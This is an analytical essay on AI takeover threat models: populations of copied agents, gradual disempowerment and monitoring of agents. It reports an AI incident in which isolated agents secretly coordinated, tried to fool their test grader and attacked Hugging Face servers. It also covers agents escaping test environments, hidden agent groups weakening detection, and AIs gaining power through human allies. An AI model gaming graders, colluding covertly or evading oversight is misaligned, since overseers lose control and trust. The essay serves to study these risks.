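A copied AI model is as good as the original and can start work at once, whereas a human surgeon needs decades to grow up, go to school and train. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can also copy an agent's memory, so a new agent can begin with all of an older agent's experience. A company can run a thousand copies for an afternoon, stop them, and restart them a month later where they left off.

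Copies can also share what they learn after training. They can write notes for one another, as people do, but a model can read several books' worth of notes in seconds. A company can also record one agent's work and use it to train the model that all the agents run. Copies can even learn jointly. When a neural network learns, each example slightly changes its internal numbers, and copies working on different examples can average their changes and all apply the result. If a thousand copies each spend a day on a different legal case, they can all end the day having learned something from every case, whereas human lawyers would have to tell one another about their cases.

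Finally, copies can work in parallel with less management. In a firm where each manager supervises ten people, 100,000 workers need five levels of managers, and managers at each level summarize what they hear before passing it on. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so a very large organization might need few levels or none.

They also mention limits. A recording of someone's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make such decisions, because it does not show what would have happened if that person had chosen differently. They also say that groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, not from specializing, since the "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. Specialization mattered a great deal to people. Einstein, they note, could not have worked out general relativity if he had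 had to farm or hunt for his food. They consider it an open question whether a group of near-identical copies can achieve more than the same copies working separately.

### Counting the copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimated how many copies there might be of an AI that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. He imagined this AI arriving around 2036. Training it would take far more computing than running it for a day, so anyone with enough computers to train it could run a great many copies.

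He based his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that one copy would use 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training budget would buy:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times Google's staff, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If training had taken three months and the company then used the same machines only to run copies, more than a billion could run at once. Karnofsky calls this a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research ways to run themselves more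 cheaply.

The number of copies depends heavily on both assumptions. If the training run were a thousand times smaller, the same calculation would give 300,000 copies. If instead each copy needed ten times as much computing, which was Cotra's central estimate, there would be a tenth as many copies. But Karnofsky says her central estimates taken together would give a larger population than his, because they also imply that training takes more computing. A company would also need some of its machines to serve customers and train the next model.

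Even so, a shortage of copies might not last long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. If the trends held for a decade, computers could run ten billion times as many agents as they can today. Genewein and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold, and that more capable models may each need much more computing.

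### From numbers to power

A population of copies would still lack hands, factories and electricity, which an AI cannot seize or rebuild, according to step 3 of the collective-intelligence argument. Karnofsky argues that people would supply these. Companies would use AI systems in their decision-making because it was profitable, and might let them drive cars, operate robots and fly military drones. Hostile AIs would have no reason to cause trouble early, so they would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, just as people planning a revolution avoid hopeless attacks on the government.

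The AIs would be vulnerable because people could attack or switch off the places where most of their computers were. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run safely. Human allies might rent it for them in return for money or promises, or under threat. AIs might also use a company's computers while appearing to do the company's work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries.

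Karnofsky presents this as speculation about how a takeover might work, not as a forecast, and he sets aside why AIs would want one. He also doesn't really dispute step 3. His AIs gain power through people who employ, trust or fear them, as Cortés did through his allies in Mexico, rather than by building an industrial society by themselves. He disagrees with the collective-intelligence argument mainly about how reassuring step 3 is, because he thinks companies will put AI systems into most institutions before anyone knows whether that is safe.

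He also considers a world in which people keep AI scarce. Borrowing a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, he says there would then be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough computers could make a few copies of itself, recruit some people, earn money and rent more machines. This case is hard to fit into the definition of a lone AI, because the AI could become many by copying itself.

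### One mind or many

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this possibility "collective superintelligence": a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists today. It would do best on problems that can be divided into parts. He also thought that if the members became increasingly connected, they might eventually form one mind. The difference between a collective superintelligence and a single superintelligent machine may therefore be one of degree, with no clear point at which one becomes the other.

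Genewein and colleagues describe several points on this scale. At one end, vast collectives of nearly identical agents constantly share what they know and act almost as one. At the other, very different agents buy and sell services in markets, and the abilities of the whole might surpass what any participant understands. In between, "group agents" such as a fully automated corporation could have aims that none of their members has, much as a human corporation can already pursue a lawsuit that most of its staff think foolish.

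They call a system superintelligent only if it would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on one problem with 2010 technology, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less. That is a high standard, but its scale is that of a research field or a large corporation, not all of civilization. An AI collective could meet it and still be weaker than the world's combined governments and industries, so the collective-intelligence argument would still be relevant.

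The best-known recent stories of AI takeover also involve many copies. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its best model, which the scenario equates with 50,000 of the best human programmers working thirty times faster. By September it runs 300,000 copies of a better model, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. If speed could fully replace numbers, that would equal 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, people give the AIs factories and a role in the military before the AIs turn against them.

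Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of a model called Sable, which its makers run on about 200,000 computer chips at once. That is the number of chips, not copies. The book treats Sable as a single character with a single plan, even though it later spreads to other computers. Both stories therefore describe AI systems as numerous as a society that act as one mind. This makes the stories frightening, but neither gives much evidence that so many copies would act as one.

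### AI populations in 2026

We can compare these predictions with large AI populations that already exist. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. This is one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure but more than a seventh of the first workforce in *AI 2027*. The count covers only one platform at one company.

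These agents are less able than those in either scenario. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It does none of the measured work without people. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, finish 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks of one kind. If a project needed ten such research tasks in a row, each with a 46 percent chance of success, it would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts. Retrying failed tasks would help a great deal, but only if someone or something noticed the failures. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November that the research organization had given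 six models some of its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

Copies of an AI system are not always cheap to run. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that price, a company would not run hundreds of millions of copies.

Populations of AI agents do best on work that divides easily. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes an experiment in which each agent studied the effects of disrupting a particular gene in mouse brain cells and searched the literature for an explanation. The agents finished in 32 minutes what the researchers estimate would take people months to a year. A single agent with the largest workload cited 11 scientific references, while the group cited more than 700. In blind comparisons, experts preferred the group's reports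 75 percent of the time. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) reports that the experiment used 1,946 agents, whose leads still need laboratory testing, and that the study does not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

OpenAI also announced in 2026 that about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One agent working without a break would need about a century to do that many hours of work. This suggests that a large population can solve a hard problem, not just many easy ones, though we don't know how many agents the solution needed.

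In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster, but argues that each increase in their number adds less to their chance of solving the hardest ones. Suppose output grows as the number of agents raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the agents doubles the output. If it is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and if it is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion commonly assume a power of 1 or more. In one of the models Naam cites, doubling the research labor makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. But he says the amount of text AI processed per OpenAI researcher rose 124-fold while the researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, which corresponds to a power of about 0.1.

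The OpenAI figure is an unreliable guide, because experiments also need computers and time, and a researcher may use AI to choose better experiments instead of running more. But simple statistics give a reason to expect something like Naam's result when many agents attempt the same problem. If the quality of independent attempts follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1, so each thousandfold increase adds less than the one before. Copies that build on one another's results, as scientists do, could escape this limit, but a society of 936 AI scientists was much less inventive than human researchers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 89 percent of the human papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept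 or problem, against 20 percent of the agents' studies.

Naam's objection concerns limits on how clever a population can become, but Karnofsky's argument does not depend on the population becoming very clever. An army gets stronger when it has more soldiers of the same ability, and a thousand agents can break into a thousand different computers. Diminishing returns matter more to forecasts in which the population quickly invents technology that nobody else has.

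### An attack that nobody ordered

The clearest example of a population of AI agents acting against its owner's wishes comes from July 2026. During a security test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Cotra's personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the attacking agents gained access to dozens of servers and exposed some private data, but customers' data and services were unaffected. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model.

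Cotra had spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack with two colleagues, and the three published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). She found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their test, and that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. She had expected to find that a few agents had separately gone astray while looking for the answers.

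Cotra says the incident feels like more than half the distance from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a group might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, until it controlled the company. These are personal estimates, and "half the distance" is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the remaining steps would require. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and they were trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to govern. But the incident is strong evidence for one part of Karnofsky's scenario, that hundreds of agents can organize themselves around a shared aim without anyone telling them to.

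Most agents on MoltBook ignored one another's questions. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, had similar tasks and faced the same kind of grader, so each could benefit from what the others found out. This suggests that agents cooperate poorly when they have no reason to cooperate, and that experiments that give them no reason to will make them look less capable of cooperating than they are.

### Whether copies share goals

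Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate. One objection is that identical programs need not have the same goals. If each copy of a model seeks a high score for itself, the copies are rivals. Copies also receive different instructions and information, and their situations differ more the longer they run. A trading program at one bank, for example, has no reason to seek profits for the copy at another bank.

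The July attack gives mixed evidence about how well AI copies would cooperate. Cotra was struck that agents seldom left the work to others, and that several accepted an early end to their own test to learn something useful to the group. If copies will do this, they may cooperate better than soldiers or employees, who usually care about surviving. But War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* quotes one agent as concluding, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expects to fail loses little by giving up, so the sacrifice may not have been very altruistic. The same article reports that some agents refused to join an attack they recognized as wrong. Around 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part, but we don't know how many of them refused and how many never had the chance.

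Copies don't behave identically, but a takeover doesn't need all of them. The agents that refused did not stop the others. A population would be safer if the unwilling members reported the rest, and developers could try to train models to do that. The size of the population would then help protect against a takeover, because more members could report it.

Secrecy also gets harder as a plot grows. If each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the plot away in any week, the plot has about a 37 percent chance of staying secret for one week and almost no chance of lasting ten. Human conspiracies fail for this reason. The calculation assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, but copies that share a habit of discretion might all keep quiet. It also assumes that someone notices a mistake. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that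 OpenAI's staff had seen agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of their test environments as early as May, two months before the attack.

People cannot watch so many agents themselves. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checks every action of Anthropic's agents before it happens, and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 out of more than a billion. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and passes about 50 of them to people. Karnofsky worried that the AIs people used for help would side with the other AIs. At Anthropic, automatic reviewers see most of the evidence before any person does, so a hostile population of agents would have to deceive them or win them over. The monitoring might well be good enough to prevent this, but that would depend more on the monitors' reliability than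 on human vigilance.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and then begin suddenly. The comparison is partly apt, since a rebel who sees others joining is more likely to join. But governments have put down many more uprisings than they have lost to, partly by responding to small ones. A population of AIs that tried and failed as visibly as OpenAI's agents did would give people the same opportunity to respond.

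### Rivals who trade

The economist Robin Hanson has a different objection, which he has pressed since an online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He expects many owners to have powerful AI at about the same time. Useful technology usually consists of many small improvements, and no firm invents more than a few of them, so firms grow by buying, licensing and copying one another's work. An AI project would fall behind if it cut itself off from this exchange, but taking part would help its rivals keep up. Farming and industry made the world far richer, yet no single farm or factory came to own everything. Hanson therefore thinks one AI project is very unlikely to outgrow all the others combined.

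He applies the collective-intelligence argument to AI companies. He accepts that AI may become enormously powerful, but adds that each AI will still depend on a society that includes other AIs.

Whether he is right depends on how long a leader could keep growing faster than everyone else. Suppose a project starts with 1 percent of the world's productive resources. If it doubles in size every year while the rest of the world doubles every two years, it will need about 13 years to match everyone else combined, which gives rivals plenty of time to copy it. If it doubles every month while the others stand still, it will need less than seven months. A large population of AI copies could make the fast case more likely by doing most of a company's research, so that the company needed fewer ideas from outside. But a trained model is a file, which rivals can steal much more easily than they can copy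 a factory.

Karnofsky answers that rivalry among owners does not help if the AIs cooperate. The outcome then depends on the AIs' numbers and resources relative to people's, regardless of which companies own the AIs. This reply works if AIs from different owners have more in common with one another than with the people they work for. The July attack doesn't show that they do. A few agents of a second model joined in, but both models belonged to OpenAI and were taking the same kind of test. Agents from competing firms, trained to earn money for those firms, would have stronger reasons to expose one another. They would also find it harder to trust one another, because each might have been told to set a trap.

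Hanson has also argued that people can be safe from AIs that lack human values, as long as the AIs have reason to obey the law. AIs that trade with one another need contracts and property rights, and if they began seizing people's property, no AI could be sure that its own was safe. Human societies give this some support, since investors often do well in countries whose rulers dislike them but need their money. But rulers have also robbed one group while respecting everyone else's property, as European colonists did when they traded peacefully among themselves on land they had taken. Whether the law kept protecting people would probably depend on how easily the AIs could distinguish human owners from other owners, and on whether people still had anything the AIs needed.

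## Scenarios in which institutions come to run on AI

Hanson's argument that AIs would respect human property depends partly on whether people still have something the AIs need, and the same question arises about human institutions. If power comes mostly from institutions, as the collective-intelligence argument claims, AI systems could gain power by doing the institutions' work. They would not have to defeat civilization, because companies and governments would have chosen to use them.

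This outcome is consistent with all four steps of the argument, which cover only a lone AI. People who fear this outcome usually accept step 1. They worry that institutions will keep their power while people lose their say in how institutions use that power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human work and consent, without any sudden seizure of power. It could happen even if the AIs did not want power or conspire, and each did just what its employer asked.

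### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on human work gives people more influence. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Institutions that run on human work have to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to cooperate, even when nobody demands it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

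Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. A company that kept people checking every decision would then be slower than its rivals. Students and employers would stop investing in skills that machines were about to acquire, which would make people easier to replace. Wages might rise at first, because the remaining human tasks would be valuable, and then collapse before machines could do everything, so good wages during the change would not show that the danger had passed.

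Culture has a similar safeguard. Beliefs and customs have always needed living people to carry them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could go on spreading such an ideology whatever it did to people.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. This could happen while most people were pleased with how things were going. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. That would require several more things to go wrong, including every government failing to redistribute income.

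### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Imagine a country whose government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on workers' wages and spending. The president wants to cancel an election, and half the workforce goes on strike for a month. The treasury loses about $3.3 billion ($80 billion × 1/2 × 1/12), and the trains stop. The president orders the army to clear the streets, but many soldiers refuse because they have relatives in the crowd, and the election goes ahead.

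Twenty years later, AI systems do most of the country's work, and the government gets most of its revenue by taxing the companies that own them. Workers now provide only $8 billion of the $100 billion. The same strike costs the treasury about $330 million, and the trains keep running. A few hundred technicians operate the surveillance systems and drones that have replaced most of the police and army. The constitution has not changed, and the new president may be no worse than the old one, but the government would now lose much less by canceling an election.

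The government also has less reason to treat people well in ordinary times. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they needed their people's taxes, labor and military service. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

The best available evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income and need little from their citizens in taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such states can act more independently of their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception that suggests a well-established democracy can survive a windfall. It was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, though it also still taxes its people heavily. Oil states can't show what would happen if AI replaced government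 workers, because they all still need human police and clerks.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Few of them could hurt the government by striking, and none serve as soldiers, yet democracies spend heavily on them. Votes can therefore protect people whose work the state does not need. But pensioners have working children, and workers expect to become pensioners, so the elderly have allies whom the state does need. Nobody would have such allies in a country where hardly anyone worked.

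People might also not notice the change until late. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), human control over military systems could shrink in steps so small that no one detects the loss until people have given up their authority, and researchers still lack a formal definition they could use to measure this process.

### How the loss spreads

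One institution can protect people when another fails them, as governments do when they regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence institutions have over one another can also do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth for decades to influence both governments and public opinion. In the imaginary country, the companies that pay nearly all the taxes could lobby against any limit on replacing workers and use their profits to persuade the public.

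A good remedy in one area can worsen the problem in another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the state for money, when the state had previously depended on their taxes. Similarly, a government that could block manipulative AI content would have more power over what its citizens read.

It is less clear why economies, cultures and states should influence one another mostly for the worse. They now serve people fairly well, and might help one another continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each has its own incentive to replace people with AI. A company wants lower costs, an army wants faster weapons, and a lonely person wants a companion who is always patient. This is a good reason to expect pressure everywhere at once, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure will be.

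### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano (2019) described a similar decline in *What failure looks like*. He noted that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaigner can test a hundred ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but nobody can test in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so he expected it to widen the gap between the goals people can measure and the ones they care about.

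A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes. At first the system would prevent crimes, but later it might discourage complaints instead because that worked better. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures, until the whole arrangement became too complicated for them to correct. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He expected people to get richer for a while, and thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

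He added a more violent second half, in which some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well until it is safe for them to stop. But he thought people might also lose control without any open disaster. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that the automated forces ignored it.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano compared the AIs to 100 billion employees to whom people have delegated their work. He said people could not then reverse the change, because AIs that did not want them to would be doing almost everything in the world. This assumes that the AIs have goals of their own. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if the AIs had no such goals, people could become unable to reverse the change because they had come to depend on the systems.

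*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI causes it. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that continues in much the same way whoever carries out each part. Critch's main examples are wars and economies. In one story, automated companies in mining, construction and power supply trade mainly with one another, until they can operate without anyone outside their network. They gradually use up resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

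Critics asked why an AI director loyal to a company's owners would not warn them. Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop asking for approval, because the meetings made the company slower than its competitors. Every board would want the others to slow down too, but they would fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law might discourage them from trying.

The size of the competitive disadvantage matters a great deal. Suppose two companies each earn a return of 10 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays 1 percent of its profit to its owners and so grows by 9.9 percent a year. After a century, the first company is only about 9.5 percent larger. If the second company instead pays out half its profit, it grows by 5 percent a year, and the first would be about 105 times as large after a century. Competition would therefore not force companies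 to stop paying modest dividends.

Human approval could cost much more than that, for example in a market where prices change every second and a manager takes an hour to reply. If so, competition would remove people from decisions long before it took away their income. This would be closer to the milder version of gradual disempowerment than to Critch's ending.

### How quickly institutions are adopting AI

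Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, group AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but were nothing like a new species. They expect institutions to adopt AI slowly, people to stay in control of it, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI systems. In slides with the same title, Narayanan explains part of the delay by separating the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, people's first use of those products, and organizations' adaptation to them. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. A company that reorganizes its work around the editor has reached the last stage, which usually takes longest.

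American surveys support the claim about speed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Firms' earlier expectations were fairly accurate. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that about the same share were using it at the end of June.

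Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI rose by 68 percent in the year to September 2025. We cannot extend that trend into 2026, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The broader question would produce a higher figure even if no firm had changed its use of AI.

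These percentages also count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent used AI. Even so, 57 percent of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Individual workers seem to be ahead of their employers in using AI, since Allen reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

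Most American firms did not use AI in early 2026, and few were close to running on it. This is good evidence against the prediction that institutions will hand control to AI within a year or two, but weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which is a theory about slow change. The surveys measure whether firms use AI, not how much authority they give it, so a firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a firm where AI sets the prices. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, which would be a better test.

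*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The people who adopted electricity still had to decide what to do with it, whereas an AI system can make some of those decisions itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that organizations choose how much to delegate, and that a company that gives an unreliable system too much authority will lose money. The risk of such losses would restrain companies, but less so as AI became more reliable.

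AI can reduce a worker's influence without replacing her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents directly. A lawyer might first lose clients to another lawyer who uses AI well, and only later to a firm with hardly any lawyers.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson criticizes the scenario in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He thinks the convincing versions either involve misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their owners do not share, or end with a few people holding most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues predict that wages will disappear, but Davidson replies that people will still own the machines and receive the income from them. Their AI advisers could invest that income as skillfully as any AI could invest for itself, and governments could tax whatever the AIs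 earned.

Davidson has similar doubts about the loss of political power. He thinks dozens of people control the few leading AI companies and powerful states. If their AIs are honest, those people will learn from them that they are about to lose control, and will have strong reason to make a deal with one another. He guesses that everybody losing power, even after engineers have learned to make AIs do what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

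Kulveit replied that holding an office is different from holding power. Britain's tax authority still has the king's title in its name, but while medieval kings had a lot of control over customs duties and could spend the money, today's king has neither power. Kulveit thinks states and large companies already work somewhat like this, with the person in charge serving the institution more than directing it. An AI that worked for a government would be loyal to the government itself, so it might bypass the ministers who were supposed to command it.

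The example of the kings shows that an office can outlive its power, but not that the power usually slips away unnoticed. As another participant pointed out, English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Both knew they had rivals, and those rivals were people who wanted the power for themselves. Davidson also asked why ministers would not see the problem coming and change the AI's instructions, and Kulveit's example does not answer that.

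Ownership may also be less secure than Davidson assumes. Someone who replied on Kulveit's behalf observed that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. People who lived entirely on dividends would be in the pensioner's position, and they would need the state to protect their shares when it no longer needed them. Davidson's reasoning works better for people who control or can influence the state than for people who only own assets.

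Davidson then tried to make the best case for the view he was criticizing. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In his scenario, people come to prefer flattering AIs to truthful ones, and many decide it is fine for AIs to use resources for purposes no human values. Those who object own less each year because they are reluctant to use the AIs that make money fastest. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

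Davidson's criticism works against the claim that everybody would lose influence, which needs many more assumptions than the claim that most people would. But it offers little reassurance to most people, because a citizen of the imaginary country has lost her influence whether her president commands the drones or only appears to.

### Resistance

Most of these scenarios give people little part in stopping the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including many feedback loops that make things worse and none that make things better. He says real societies react to new technology, including to what they expect it to do. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI might similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval long before AI could run a government. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

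People have forced a change of course many times, as when movements won limits on working hours after factories spread. But Jedlička goes too far when he says that the scenarios show societies sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and stop the process, and answer that the companies gaining from it would use their wealth to shape policy and opinion. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. A critic therefore has to show that resistance would succeed, not just that it would occur.

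Preventing permanent disempowerment might not require stopping AI altogether. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Depending on machines does not by itself meet this definition. People also depend on pilots and power engineers, but they can change the laws that govern their work. By this standard, the loss in the imaginary country becomes permanent when citizens can no longer replace the government or force it to change, which may happen long after AI starts to do most of the work.

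Nobody can say how long that would take. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the following five years, which were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. This is a reason to distrust any detailed account of how institutions will change, including reassuring ones.

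### AI systems that check one another

The proposal by Evans and colleagues to govern AI agents through defined roles and mutual checks, described earlier, is meant for institutions that contain many AI systems. They compare it to the American founders' separation of powers because they argue that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. They also want people to remain part of these institutions.

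Such checks could slow gradual disempowerment by helping governments keep up with the companies they regulate. If one of the police systems Christiano describes began to suppress complaints, an independent system that interviewed victims might detect the suppression.

But the proposal would also speed up part of the process, because every AI auditor does a job that an official might have done. If a role matters more than whoever fills it, the people in it are replaceable. Kulveit and colleagues put much of their hope in the ability of a soldier or a clerk to refuse an order, which the role doesn't include. An AI judge could follow every rule of its office and never refuse to apply an unjust law, whereas a human judge might refuse.

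Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the theory of what goes wrong, also emphasizes roles. He explains that "agent-agnostic" processes are those we understand better through roles, such as producer and consumer, than through particular agents. To predict how a market will fail, he would ask whether it has monopolies, unions and effective regulation before asking what any one firm might do. If he is right, putting well-behaved AIs into the existing roles would not stop a harmful process, but changing the roles might.

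Christiano had a more basic worry, that automated checkers might start to seek influence themselves. He argued that people can suppress influence-seeking AI systems only if they can outthink them, so once the AIs are cleverer than people, the checking has to be automated.

Institutions could limit these problems by reserving some roles for people, even when a machine could fill them better. The proposal by Evans and colleagues seems more likely to protect people if it includes such roles. Juries are slower than judges and know less law, but many legal systems keep them because the state then needs ordinary people's agreement before it can punish someone. A law might similarly require human consent to call off an election or use force against a crowd. It would work only if those people could understand the question without relying entirely on the AI's account of it, which is the ability that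 Krakauer expects them to lose. It would also make a government slower than rivals that had no such rule.

### How researchers divided the risk in 2021

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers, asking them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The list included a single superintelligence taking control, scenarios based on the two halves of Christiano's account, war, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, many were unsure of their own answers, and no scenario had general support.

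The survey doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents were asked to assume that one had happened. They had also chosen to work on these dangers, so they were not typical of AI researchers. And they answered before companies had deployed AI agents on a large scale, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest. But even then, many of the people most worried about AI did not think a lone superintelligence was the main danger.
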